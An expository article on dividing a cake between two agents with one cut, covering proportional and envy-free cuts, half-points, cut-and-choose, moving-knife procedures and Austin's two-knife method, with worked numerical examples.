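# Dividing a cake between two agents with one cut: cut-and-choose, moving knives and marks

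## The cake, the two agents and the cuts that are fair to both

Fair cake-cutting is the mathematical study of how to divide a single good among people who disagree about which parts are worth most. The cake stands for any good that can be cut at any point and whose parts differ, such as a strip of land, the hours of a day in a shared meeting room, or a block of advertising time. When there are two agents and the cake lies along a line, one cut gives each of them a connected piece. The remaining questions are where to cut and who gets which side.

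The modern theory begins with the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who published the problem in 1948 together with a method, devised by his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, for sharing a cake fairly among any number of people. According to MacTutor's online page *Knaster*, the three began to think about fair division during the Second World War. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, credits them with being the first to see cake sharing as a mathematically interesting problem. The custom by which one person cuts and the other chooses is much older, and it already gives a fair result for two people. Its cut is usually not the only fair one, because two people who value the cake differently tend to have a range of fair cuts available. The procedures for two agents differ mainly in which of these cuts they produce.

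### What a piece is worth

Let the cake be an interval [0, c], where c is its length. Each agent has a value measure, a function that gives the agent's value for every part of the cake. Values are finite and never negative. They are also additive, so the value of two parts that do not overlap is the sum of their separate values. A single point is worth nothing, so it does not matter which agent gets the point where the cake is cut. This assumption also rules out a cherry that has value but no width, which no cut could divide.

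We can picture an agent's value measure as a curve above the cake. The curve's height at a point is the agent's value density there, and the area under the curve over a piece is that piece's value. An agent who cares only about size has a flat curve.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, distinguish between absolute and relative values. An agent's relative value for a piece is its absolute value divided by that agent's absolute value for the whole cake, so the whole cake has relative value 1 for everyone. Suppose A values the whole cake at 12 and a piece of it at 4, while B values the whole cake at 3 and the same piece at 2. The piece has a higher absolute value to A, but its relative value is one third to A and two thirds to B. Most papers on cake-cutting set the value of the whole cake to 1 from the start, which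 does no harm as long as the cake stays the same. If the cake grows, however, an unchanged piece becomes a smaller fraction of the total, so someone who tracked only relative values would report a loss where there was none.

Endriss doubts that the values of two different agents can be compared, because it may be reasonable to say that a person likes chocolate more than potatoes but unreasonable to claim that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai describe cases where the comparison does make sense. For example, if one firm wants to drill for oil on a plot and another wants to build housing there, economic models can estimate the value of both uses in money. The two standard definitions of fairness avoid the problem, because each compares an agent's value for one thing with the same agent's value for another.

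### Why each agent gets a single interval

An agent with additive utility who receives a share in several pieces adds up their values. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai study agents with connected utility, for whom the utility of a share is the value of the best single interval in it. Their main example is land, where one large plot can hold a house but scattered small patches are close to useless. A long television advertisement also has to run without interruption. Jankó, Joó and colleagues (2023) observe in *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting* that a team can do more with a meeting room in one two-hour slot than in six slots of twenty minutes. Without some restriction of this kind, an agent may end up with what the mathematician Walter Stromquist called a "countable union of crumbs".

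The restriction can cost both agents a good deal. Take a cake of six slices, each of length 1 and uniform inside, with these absolute values from an example by Segal-Halevi and Sziklai:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents value the whole cake at 12. With additive utility, B can take the two middle slices and A the four around them, which gives each agent 8, or two thirds of its value. With connected utility, this division gives A only 4, because A's best single interval is now a pair of neighbouring slices. If each agent must get an interval worth at least half of the cake by their own measure, the cut has to fall in the exact middle, and both get 6.

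An agent with connected utility gains nothing from a second interval, so a divider may as well give each agent just one. If the two intervals make up the whole cake, this is a one-cut division, in which one agent gets [0, x] and the other gets [x, c] for some cut point x. An agent's connected utility for a single interval equals the agent's value for it, so one-cut divisions can be analysed using additive values, with connectedness already accounted for by the restriction to single intervals.

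### Two tests of fairness

A division between two agents is proportional if each gets at least half of the cake's value by their own measure, and envy-free if neither values the other's piece more than their own. No procedure can guarantee both agents more than half, because two agents with identical value measures cannot both get more.

When two agents have additive values and the whole cake is handed out, a division is envy-free exactly when each agent gets at least half the cake by their own valuation. Let v be A's relative value, X A's piece and Y B's piece, so that v(X) + v(Y) = 1. If A has no envy, then v(X) ≥ v(Y), so v(X) is at least 1/2. Conversely, if v(X) ≥ 1/2, then v(Y) = 1 − v(X) is at most 1/2, so A has no envy. The same argument covers B. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, can therefore write the envy-free condition for their two players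 as a value of at least 1/2 for each. With three agents, an envy-free division still gives each agent at least 1/3, but the converse fails because an agent can value their own piece at 1/3 and another agent's piece at 1/2.

The proof requires the two agents to receive the whole cake between them. If the divider throws some of it away, v(X) + v(Y) drops below 1, and having as much as the other agent no longer guarantees a half. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2015) point out in *Waste Makes Haste* that even giving nothing to anybody is envy-free.

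Arzi, Aumann and Dombb (2011) give another example in *Throw One's Cake — and Eat It Too*. Two children, Alice and Bob, share a chocolate cake with a line of candies along the middle. Alice likes the base and is indifferent to the candies, while Bob cares only for the candies. An envy-free division of the whole cake into two connected pieces has to cut it along the middle, which gives each child half. Now suppose the cake has length 1 and the candies lie between 0.49 and 0.51. If we throw away the last 0.02 at the right-hand end and cut at 0.49, Alice gets the piece from 0 to 0.49 and Bob gets the piece from 0.49 to 0.98. Bob has all the candies, twice as many as before. Alice values both pieces at 0.49, so she doesn't envy Bob, but she has less than half of the cake. The division is therefore envy-free but not proportional.

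A proportional division between two agents with additive values is always envy-free, even if the divider throws out some of the cake. Each agent has at least half of the original cake by their own measure, so neither can think that the other has more than half. An envy-free division may not be proportional if some of the cake is thrown out.

The proof also needs additivity, which can fail under connected utility when a share consists of several intervals. If A gets the four outer slices of the six, A's utility is 4. B's two middle slices would also be worth 4 to A, so A has no envy. But 4 is only a third of what the whole cake is worth to A, even though all of it has been allocated. One-cut divisions allocate the whole cake and give each agent a single interval, so proportional and envy-free cuts are the same, and "fair" can mean either.

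### Half-points

A half-point of an agent is a point with half of the cake's value, for that agent, on each side of it. Every agent has one. Let F(x) be the agent's relative value for the piece [0, x]. Then F(0) = 0 and F(c) = 1, and F has no jumps, since a jump would put value on a single point. By the intermediate value theorem, F must therefore equal 1/2 somewhere. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007), in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, compare the half-point to the median of a probability distribution. Like a median, it can be far from the cake's midpoint. If nearly all the value lies near the left end of the cake, so does the half-point.

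Some agents have more than one. F never goes down, but it runs level wherever the agent sees no value, and if it runs level at a height of exactly 1/2, every point of that stretch is a half-point. Another six-slice cake from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai has this feature:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

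B values the whole cake at 4 and the first two slices together at 2. The third and fourth slices are worth nothing to B, so every point from 2 to 4 is a half-point for B. A values the whole cake at 6.5. A's only half-point is 2.375, inside the third slice, where the value to the left reaches 3.25. Some stretches are worthless to A too, but none of them includes that point.

An agent is hungry if they put positive value on every stretch of the cake, however short. For such an agent, F strictly increases from one end of the cake to the other, and there is exactly one half-point.

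### Which cuts are fair

Suppose two hungry agents, A and B, have half-points h_A and h_B, labelled so that h_A ≤ h_B. If h_A < h_B, a division with one cut at x is proportional exactly when h_A ≤ x ≤ h_B and A gets the left piece. If h_A = h_B, the cut must be at that point, and either agent can take either piece.

Such divisions are proportional. If x is at or to the right of h_A, the piece [0, x] contains [0, h_A], which is worth half the cake to A. If x is at or to the left of h_B, the piece [x, c] contains [h_B, c], which is worth half the cake to B.

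No other division is fair to both agents. If the cut x is to the left of h_A, the left piece is worth less than half to both agents, so whoever takes it gets less than a fair share. If x is to the right of h_B, the same is true of the right piece. So x must lie between the half-points or at one of them. If the half-points differ, A must take the left piece and B the right. When x is to the right of h_A, the right piece is worth less than half to A, so A must take the left one. When x is at h_A, it is to the left of h_B, so the left piece is worth less than half to B, who must take the right one.

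Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove this second half of the lemma for division rules that are proportional and weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other allowed division is strictly better for both agents. For one-cut divisions, their proof requires only proportionality.

The lemma relies on the agents being hungry where it says "less than half". If an agent isn't hungry, a piece can stop short of one of that agent's half-points and still be worth half, and the lemma fails. This happens on the cake whose middle is worthless to B, where both orders are possible. With A on the left, every cut from 2.375 to 4 is fair. With B on the left, every cut from 2 to 2.375 is fair. At 2.2, for instance, B's left piece is worth 2 out of 4 and A's right piece is worth 3.6 out of 6.5. In general, whether or not the agents are hungry, a cut at x with A on the left is fair when x is at or to the right of A's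 first half-point and at or to the left of B's last one. The same holds with the names exchanged. Not all of these cuts are equally sensible. With A on the left, a cut at 4 gives A everything that A values and still leaves B with half, so a cut at 3 wastes the piece between 3 and 4, which only A values.

For hungry agents, the part of the cake between the two half-points is the surplus interval. A can have half the cake from [0, h_A] alone and B can have half from [h_B, c] alone, so the stretch in the middle is left over. A cut at h_A gives the whole surplus to B. As the cut moves right, A's piece grows and B's shrinks, until a cut at h_B gives the whole surplus to A. No fair cut is therefore better than another for one agent without being worse for the other, so neither of the two standard senses of fairness determines where in the interval to cut.

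If the cut falls strictly inside the surplus interval, both agents get more than half. Jankó and colleagues show why this matters with the example of siblings who inherit an estate. The siblings can always sell it and split the money, and a division that gives each exactly half by their own measure is hardly better than that. But if one part is good farmland and the other has coal under it, and one sibling farms while the other owns a coal factory, each can get a piece they value at well over half.

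Among hungry agents, both can get more than half from a one-cut division if and only if their half-points differ. If they differ, a cut strictly inside the surplus interval gives both more than half. If both half-points are at h, then wherever the cut falls, one of the two pieces lies within [0, h] or [h, c], and its owner gets at most half. Jankó and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of agents and contrast it with a result that Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published in 1961: if agents may receive disconnected shares, any disagreement between two value measures is enough to give everyone more than their due. In the first six-slice cake, A and B disagree about every slice, but both have their half-point at 3, so one cut cannot give both more than half.

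### Finding the half-points

Agents know their own value measures but the divider does not, so the divider has to ask them questions. In a cut query, the divider asks an agent for the point that has a given value to its left. In an evaluation query, the divider asks an agent how much a given piece is worth to them. Jack Robertson and William Webb proposed these two queries, and Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall later formalized the model.

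Two cut queries, one to each agent at relative value 1/2, find a half-point for each agent. If both agents are hungry, these half-points determine all the fair cuts. If an agent has several half-points, the answer to the query depends on a convention. In *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025), a cut query returns the smallest suitable point, while Jankó and colleagues use the largest. The agent with the worthless middle would answer 2 under the first convention and 4 under the second.

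Evaluation queries alone are enough if a small error is acceptable. The divider asks what the left half of the cake is worth, moves left if the answer is more than 1/2 and right if it is less, and repeats the step at the midpoint of the half that remains. Ten questions narrow the search to about a thousandth of the cake's length. The problem is harder for three or more agents who each want a connected piece. Stromquist proved that no finite series of cut and evaluation queries can always find an exactly envy-free division for them, even when values are additive, as Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026) note in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*.

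These counts assume honest answers. If an agent reports a false half-point, the divider will compute the wrong surplus interval. An agent who knows something about the other's tastes may have good reason to misreport.

### A cake of vanilla and chocolate

Brams and colleagues use a cake of length 1 that is vanilla on [0, 1/2] and chocolate on (1/2, 1]. Agent A likes the vanilla half twice as much as the chocolate half, so A's density is 4/3 on the vanilla and 2/3 on the chocolate. The vanilla is worth 2/3 to A and the chocolate 1/3. Agent B likes both flavours equally and has density 1 everywhere. Both agents are hungry.

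A's half-point lies inside the vanilla, where 4x/3 = 1/2, so h_A = 3/8. B's half-point is h_B = 1/2. The surplus interval runs from 3/8 to 1/2, an eighth of the cake, all of it vanilla. By the lemma, A takes the left piece and B the right one. For a cut at x in this interval, A gets 4x/3 and B gets 1 − x.

| Cut at x | A's relative value, 4x/3 | B's relative value, 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
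| 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Cuts outside the interval fail, as the lemma implies. At x = 0.3 the left piece is worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B, so neither can accept it. The same is true of the right piece at x = 0.6, which is worth about 0.27 to A and 0.4 to B. A cut inside the interval also fails if the pieces go to the wrong agents. At x = 0.45, with the pieces swapped, A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.45, and each prefers the other's piece.

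Every cut from x = 3/8 to x = 1/2 is proportional and envy-free, and the procedures for two agents differ in which of these cuts they pick. Cut-and-choose picks one end of the interval, depending on who cuts. Moving the cut to the right by one hundredth of the cake adds about 0.013 to A's relative value and takes 0.010 from B's. The sum of the two relative values, 1 + x/3, is therefore largest within the interval at x = 1/2, where B gets none of the surplus. The two relative values are equal at a cut between 0.40 and 0.45.

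## Cut-and-choose

In cut-and-choose, one agent, the cutter, divides the cake into two pieces. The other agent, the chooser, takes one, and the cutter keeps the other. If the cake is the interval [0, c], the cutter names a point x between 0 and c, and the chooser picks either [0, x] or [x, c].

Those steps are only the rules, and agents can follow them and still play badly. The cutter can cut off just a sliver, and the chooser can take the piece they like less. Macmillan's *Divide-and-Choose*, a textbook chapter, therefore treats a fair-division procedure as a set of rules together with strategies for following them. A referee who knows nothing about the agents' tastes can check whether they obey the rules but not whether they follow the strategies.

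The usual strategies for cut-and-choose are cautious. The cutter cuts at their own half-point, so that they value the two pieces equally. The chooser takes the piece they value more, or either piece if they value both equally.

### Early examples

LiCalzi and Nicolò (2005), in *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good*, name two ancient stories as the oldest known cases of fair division. In one, from Genesis 13, Abram and Lot have to separate because of a dispute over land. Abram lets Lot choose a direction and offers to go the other way, and Lot picks the plain of the Jordan. This is a loose version of cut-and-choose, because Abram offers two directions without setting an exact boundary.

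The Greek story comes from Hesiod's *Theogony*. When gods and mortals had a dispute at Mecone, Prometheus cut up an ox and divided it into two portions. He hid the meat under the animal's paunch, covered the bare bones in shining fat, and invited Zeus to choose. Zeus saw through the trick but took the bones anyway, and in anger withheld fire from humankind. Both kept to the rules, but Prometheus did not try to make the portions equal and Zeus did not take the better one. The trick also depends on a chooser who cannot tell what the portions contain, and such a chooser cannot be sure of a fair share.

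The Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty that took effect in 1994, uses the same idea. A developed country that wants to mine part of the seabed must propose how to divide it into two tracts. As Macmillan describes it, an international mining company called the Enterprise then chooses one tract and reserves it for developing countries.

### What each agent can secure

Each agent can secure at least half of the cake by their own measure, whatever the other agent does.

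Let v be the cutter's relative value and h the cutter's half-point. A cut at h gives v([0, h]) = v([h, c]) = 1/2. Whichever piece the chooser takes, the cutter keeps a piece worth exactly 1/2.

Let w be the chooser's relative value. For any cut x, w([0, x]) + w([x, c]) = 1, so the chooser gets at least 1/2 by taking the piece they value more.

Neither half of the proof uses the other agent's values. If both agents play cautiously, the result is also envy-free, because the cutter values the pieces equally and the chooser has the one they prefer.

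The cutter can guarantee themselves half only by cutting at their own half-point. After any other cut, the cutter values one piece at less than 1/2 and is left with it if the chooser takes the other. Robertson and Webb (1997) point out in *Extensions of Cut-and-Choose Fair Division* that this can happen even if the chooser is only looking after their own interests, since the two agents may share the same value measure without knowing it. The chooser can't guarantee themselves more than half, because the cutter may happen to cut at the chooser's half-point.

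These are guarantees for agents who know nothing about each other. A cutter who knows the chooser's values can often do better by cutting somewhere else.

### The value of choosing

On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, A's half-point is 3/8 and B's is 1/2. If A cuts, it cuts at 3/8. B values the left piece at 3/8 and the right at 5/8, so it takes the right. If B cuts, it cuts at 1/2. A values the left piece at 2/3 and the right at 1/3, so it takes the left.

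| Cutter | Cut at | A's relative value | B's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In both cases A gets the left piece and B gets the right, as the lemma on fair cuts requires. The roles determine only which end of the surplus interval the cut falls at. Brams and colleagues call the outcome inequitable because the chooser gets a larger relative value than the cutter.

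The same happens for any two hungry agents with h_A < h_B. Suppose A cuts at h_A. B takes the right piece, which is worth more than half to B because it consists of the surplus interval [h_A, h_B] and [h_B, c], and [h_B, c] alone is worth exactly half to B. So A gets 1/2, and B gets 1/2 plus B's relative value for the surplus interval. If B cuts at h_B, A takes the left piece, which consists of [0, h_A] and the surplus interval. Then B gets 1/2, and A gets 1/2 plus A's relative value for the surplus interval.

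An agent who switches from cutting to choosing therefore gains the value they place on the surplus interval. In the example, this gain is 1/6 for A, who likes vanilla, and 1/8 for B.

The gain can be anything from zero to almost half the cake's value. It is zero when the agents' half-points coincide, as on the first six-slice cake, where both agents get exactly half whoever cuts. It is large if, for example, A places 95 per cent of the value on the vanilla half and B places 95 per cent on the chocolate half. A's density on the vanilla is then 1.9, so A's half-point is about 0.263. If A cuts there, the left piece is worth only about 0.026 to B, so B takes the right piece and gets about 0.974, while A gets 0.5.

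If the cutter is not hungry, the chooser's share may depend on something that the cutter has no reason to care about. On the cake whose two middle slices are worthless to B, B keeps exactly half with any cut from 2 to 4, but A's share varies a great deal:

- With a cut at 2, A takes the right piece, which is worth 4 out of 6.5, or about 0.62.
- With a cut at 2.375, both pieces are worth 3.25 to A, who gets exactly half.
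- With a cut at 4, A takes the left piece and gets everything that A values.

A cautious B could make any of these cuts. *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division* (Hill and Morrison, 2008) uses a similar cake, whose middle is worth nothing to the chooser, to show that the result of cut-and-choose can be inefficient.

### Who should cut

If two hungry agents have different half-points and each expects the other to play cautiously, both would rather choose than cut. Envy-freeness does not rule out envy of the other agent's role, because it compares only the pieces.

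Manabe and Okamoto (2012), in *Meta-envy-free Cake-cutting and Pie-cutting Protocols*, call a procedure meta-envy-free if no agent wants to exchange roles with another. They want this property because agents who can't agree on who plays which role can't start. Chèze (2018), in *Don't Cry to Be the First! Symmetric Fair Division Algorithms Exist*, calls the property symmetry and defines a procedure as symmetric if each agent gets the same value, by their own measure, whatever order the procedure takes the agents in. Cut-and-choose is not symmetric, since on the cake of vanilla and chocolate A gets 1/2 in the first position and 2/3 in the second.

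Cut-and-choose passes a weaker test that Chèze takes from Aristotle's remark that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares. A division is aristotelian if agents with identical value measures get equal value. When two such agents play cut-and-choose cautiously, each gets exactly half, so the chooser has an advantage only when the agents value the cake differently.

The agents can toss a coin to decide who cuts, as *Divider-Chooser*, a chapter of the open textbook Math in Society, suggests. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (2019) proposes a random draw for the same problem with n agents. In one procedure that the paper discusses, the cutter always gets exactly 1/n of the value while the others may get more, so the agents may quarrel over who has to cut.

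If a fair coin decides who cuts, each agent can expect 1/2 plus half of their own value for the surplus interval. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, this is 7/12 (about 0.583) for A and 9/16 (about 0.563) for B. Before the toss, neither agent has a reason to prefer the other's position, so the toss settles the disagreement over who cuts and who chooses.

Tossing a coin to decide who cuts doesn't change what happens afterwards. The cut still falls at one end of the surplus interval, and the agent who loses the toss still gets exactly half while the other takes the whole surplus. Chèze insists on a procedure without chance so that no agent can feel unlucky. A cut at 7/16, halfway between the two half-points, would give A 7/12 and B 9/16 with certainty, which is what the coin gives them on average. The toss also doesn't fix the failure of cut-and-choose when the cake grows, which *Monotonicity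 and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) demonstrates with a growing strip of land on a river bank.

The preference for choosing can reverse if the agents know each other's values. According to LiCalzi and Nicolò, the procedure then selects the efficient envy-free division that is best for the cutter, so the agents compete to cut. The economist Vincent Crawford proposed in 1979 that they bid for the right to propose a division, with each bid being a fraction of a bundle fixed in advance. If everyone accepts the winner's proposal, it stands. If someone refuses, all the agents take equal shares of the goods, and the proposer also gives up the fraction of the bundle that they bid. At one bid, every agent is indifferent between proposing and responding. Crawford's scheme applies to a finite number of uniform goods. LiCalzi and Nicolò observe that it is unclear what the agents should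 bid with when they have no money and are dividing a single cake whose parts differ.

### Two questions are enough

The survey *Cake Cutting* describes how a referee can carry out cut-and-choose with two queries. The referee first makes a cut query to the cutter at relative value 1/2, which returns a point y. The referee then makes an evaluation query to learn the chooser's value for [0, y]. If that value is at least 1/2, the chooser gets [0, y], and otherwise the other piece.

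One query is not enough to guarantee a fair division. Suppose the referee asks A a single question and then divides the cake. Unless B gets the whole cake, which leaves A with nothing, B may see almost no value in its share, and the referee cannot know this without asking B.

The chooser does not need to give a number, since the referee only uses whether the chooser's value for a piece is above or below 1/2. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2019) counts this as a strength of the procedure. The cutter reveals only a pair of pieces they claim to be indifferent between, and the chooser reveals only which one they prefer. Neither agent has to form a view about any other piece, and both keep most of their preferences private.

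The drawback of this privacy is that, after the chooser has answered, the referee knows on which side of the cut the chooser's half-point lies, but not where. The surplus interval could be tiny or cover nearly the whole piece that the chooser took, so the referee can't be sure of placing a cut inside it without knowing where its other end is.

### Preferences that do not add up

Since the agents only compare pieces, the procedure can work for people who could not put a number on any of them. Robertson and Webb require that the cutter can make two pieces between which they have no preference, that the chooser can prefer one of two pieces, and that cutting does not change the total value. The result is then envy-free, even if values are not additive.

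For two agents, it is easy to show that an indifferent cut exists. Let u be any utility that changes continuously as a piece grows or shrinks, with u = 0 for no cake. Let D(x) = u([0, x]) − u([x, c]). D is −u([0, c]) at x = 0 and +u([0, c]) at x = c, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The argument doesn't assume that u is additive or that more cake is better. The corresponding result for more than two agents is much harder, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues need methods from algebraic topology to prove it.

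The guarantee of half is less robust, because its proof assumes that the values of the two pieces add up to 1. Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni note in *Disputed Lands* (2007) that this additivity can fail in many economic and political situations. Suppose two builders share a strip of land 10 units long, and both value a plot at the square of its length because large buildings earn disproportionately more. The whole strip is worth 100. The cutter cuts in the middle, and each builder gets a plot worth 25. Neither envies the other, but each has only a quarter of the strip's value. No other single cut could give both builders more, because the shorter plot is at most 5 units long.

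Endriss sets the general case as an exercise. If two pieces are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as with the building land, an envy-free division may leave both agents with less than half the cake's value. If they are worth less together, an agent without envy always has at least half, so cut-and-choose keeps its guarantee.

When additivity fails, half is no longer the right measure of what an agent can secure. Bogomolnaia and colleagues replace it with two other quantities:

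- An agent's Maxmin is the value of the worse piece in the division that makes this worse piece as good as possible. A cutter can secure it by making that division.
- An agent's minMax is the value of the better piece in the division that makes this better piece as bad as possible. A chooser can secure it by taking the better piece of whatever the cutter offers.

With additive values, the cutter's guarantee (the Maxmin) and the chooser's guarantee (the minMax) both equal half the value of the cake. In general the cutter's guarantee is at least as high as the chooser's, because at an indifferent cut both pieces have the same value, which is at least the minMax and at most the Maxmin.

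The two guarantees can differ greatly. In an example from the same paper, Ann and Bob divide 10 units of a uniform good. Ann's utility for x units is x(12 − x), which is highest at 6 units. Bob's is x(x − 6), so getting some of the good but less than 6 units is worse for him than getting nothing, while getting all 10 units gives him a utility of 40.

If Ann cuts, she makes two pieces of 5 units and gets a value of 35, while Bob has to take 5 units and gets −5. If Bob cuts, his safest option is to put the whole cake in one piece and leave the other empty. Ann then takes all 10 units and gets 20, and Bob gets 0. Both of them do better as the cutter, which is the opposite of what happens with additive values.

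Bob's safest cut also leaves him envious, since Ann's 10 units would be worth 40 to him. Only a cut in the middle makes him indifferent between the pieces, and there he is sure to get −5. An agent with additive values never has to choose between safety and avoiding envy, because a cut at the half-point prevents envy and secures the most a cautious cutter can get.

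## Moving-knife procedures

A moving-knife procedure treats both agents alike, so unlike in cut-and-choose, they don't have to agree on who cuts. A referee holds a knife over the left end of the cake and slides it slowly to the right. Either agent may call "stop" at any moment. The referee then cuts at the knife's position, the caller gets the left piece, and the other agent gets the rest.

LibreTexts' *Moving Knife* gives the rules for any number of people. The first person to call takes the piece to the left of the knife and drops out, the knife continues across the rest, and the last person gets what remains. With two people, only one call and one cut are needed. In the textbook's example, four salespeople divide the state of Washington, with the knife moving from the top of the map to the bottom.

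### Where the knife stops

A cautious agent calls when the left piece is worth half the cake to them, which guarantees them at least half whatever the other agent does. If the cautious agent calls first, they get the left piece, worth exactly 1/2 to them. If the other agent calls earlier, the cautious agent gets the right piece, which is worth more than 1/2 to them because the left piece is still worth less than 1/2.

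Suppose both agents are cautious and hungry, with h_A < h_B. The knife reaches h_A first, so A calls there and gets exactly half. B gets the right piece, which includes the whole surplus interval. Cut-and-choose gives the same division when A cuts. On the vanilla and chocolate cake, the knife stops at 3/8, A gets 1/2 and B gets 5/8.

If the referee starts at the right end instead, and the caller gets the piece to the right of the knife, B calls first, at 1/2, and the division is the same as in cut-and-choose when B cuts. The direction of the knife therefore determines the division, as the choice of cutter does in cut-and-choose. The procedure is symmetric in Chèze's sense, since listing the agents in a different order changes nothing, but it still favours one of them, because the whole surplus goes to the agent whose half-point is further from the knife's starting point. Agents who know each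 other's tastes could therefore quarrel about the direction instead of the roles. If they toss a coin for the direction, each agent's expected share is the same as when a coin decides who cuts.

If both agents call at the same moment because their half-points coincide, a coin toss can decide who gets the left piece, since each agent values both pieces at exactly half the cake.

Human callers react with a delay. Suppose the knife takes 20 seconds to cross a cake of length 1 and the caller is a fifth of a second late. The cut then falls 0.01 too far to the right. If both agents have a flat density and therefore the same half-point, the caller gets 0.51 and the other agent, who was slower to call, gets 0.49. If the half-points are well apart, a late call only gives the caller a little of the surplus. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, A would get about 0.513 and B 0.615. An agent who knows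 the other's half-point can make this kind of gain on purpose by waiting.

An agent who is not hungry may be able to call at several moments with equal safety. On the six-slice cake whose two middle slices are worthless to B, B can call at 2, which gives A more than half, or wait until A calls at 2.375, which gives A exactly half. B gets exactly half either way. The rule that the knife stops at the leftmost half-point therefore assumes that agents call as soon as the knife reaches their half-point.

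### Trimming, one knife and two knives

The one-knife procedure descends from a discrete method of Banach and Knaster. With two people, one person marks off a left-hand piece worth half the cake to them. If the other person thinks it is worth more than half, they trim it to exactly half by their own measure. The last person to mark or trim the piece takes it, and the other gets the rest, including any trimmings.

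On the vanilla and chocolate cake, the cut falls at 3/8 whichever agent starts, just as it does with a knife moving from the left. If B starts, B marks off the piece up to 1/2. A values this piece at 2/3, so A trims it to 3/8 and takes it. If A starts, A marks off the piece up to 3/8. B values this piece at less than 1/2, so B leaves it to A.

The mathematics site WhyDoMath dates the moving knife to 1961 and credits it to Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* also names them as the source of the proportional procedure for any number of people. A. K. Austin described the version for two people in 1982, as a prelude to a different procedure with two moving knives, which is the one called "Austin's procedure".

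### What a moving knife asks of people

In a discrete procedure, agents make a few decisions, one after another, and can take as long as they like over each. With a moving knife, they must judge pieces continuously and react at once. Barbanel and Brams (2010), in *Two-Person Pie-Cutting*, count this as infinitely many calculations and describe a dispute over whether to allow it. Those who object can point to the usual definition of an algorithm as a finite procedure that a Turing machine can carry out. Barbanel and Brams defend moving knives as intuitively appealing and useful for proving that a division with certain properties exists.

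The objection has little force against the one-knife procedure, because an agent can work out their half-point in advance and wait for the knife to reach it. The referee can also do without the knife by making a cut query at relative value 1/2 to each agent and cutting at the smaller answer. Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, describe Dubins and Spanier's procedure as the only moving-knife procedure that a referee can reproduce exactly with cut and evaluation queries.

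The moving knife protects the agents' privacy better than the two cut queries do, and as well as cut-and-choose does. When A calls, the referee learns A's half-point but only that B's lies further to the right.

### Austin's two knives

Austin's procedure divides the cake into two shares that are both worth exactly half to both agents. Brânzei and Nisan call such a division perfect. It works as follows:

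1. The referee slides a knife from left to right until one agent, say A, calls because the left piece is worth half to them. The knife is now at h_A.
2. The referee puts a second knife at the left end of the cake. A then moves both knives to the right, keeping the value of the piece between them at exactly 1/2 by A's own measure.
3. B calls when the piece between the knives is worth exactly 1/2 to B, and the referee cuts at both knives.
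4. A random draw decides who gets the middle piece. The other agent gets the two outer pieces.

The proof that B always gets a chance to call uses the intermediate value theorem. Let G be B's relative value for the piece between the knives. At the start of the second step, this piece is [0, h_A]. B did not call before A, so G starts at some value β ≤ 1/2. When the left knife reaches h_A, the right knife must be at the end of the cake, c, because A values [h_A, c] at half the cake. The piece between the knives is now the complement of the original piece, so G is 1 − β ≥ 1/2. G changes continuously as the knives move, so it must equal 1/2 at some point.

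If A is not hungry, a knife may reach a stretch that is worthless to A. The other knife can then stay still while this one crosses the stretch, which keeps A's value for the middle piece at 1/2. B's value still changes continuously, so the proof holds.

On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, A calls at 3/8. While both knives are over the vanilla, they move at the same speed. When the right knife enters the chocolate, it must move twice as fast as the left one, because chocolate is worth half as much to A. From then on, when the left knife is at s, the right knife is at 1/4 + 2s. B values the piece between them at its length, 1/4 + s, which equals 1/2 when s = 1/4.

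| Left knife | Right knife | A's value between the knives | B's value between the knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The knives stop at 1/4 and 3/4. The middle piece has a vanilla part of length 1/4, worth 1/3 to A, and a chocolate part of length 1/4, worth 1/6 to A. Each agent values both shares at exactly 1/2, so neither prefers one outcome of the draw to the other.

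Neither agent needs to trust the other. As long as A keeps the middle piece at 1/2, both shares are worth half to A, even if B calls at the wrong time. B can still get half if A moves the knives dishonestly, provided the referee makes sure that they move without jumps and end at h_A and c. Whatever A does, B's value for the middle piece then passes continuously from β to 1 − β, so it equals 1/2 at some point.

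The procedure does not suit agents who can use only one interval. A single cut at x makes a perfect division only if x is a half-point of both agents, so that [0, x] is worth half to each. Two hungry agents with different half-points need a second cut, which leaves one of them with two separate pieces. In the example these are [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1], and an agent with connected utility can use only the more valuable piece, which is worth 1/3 to A or 1/4 to B. If the half-points coincide, A and B are ready to call at the same moment, and one cut is enough.

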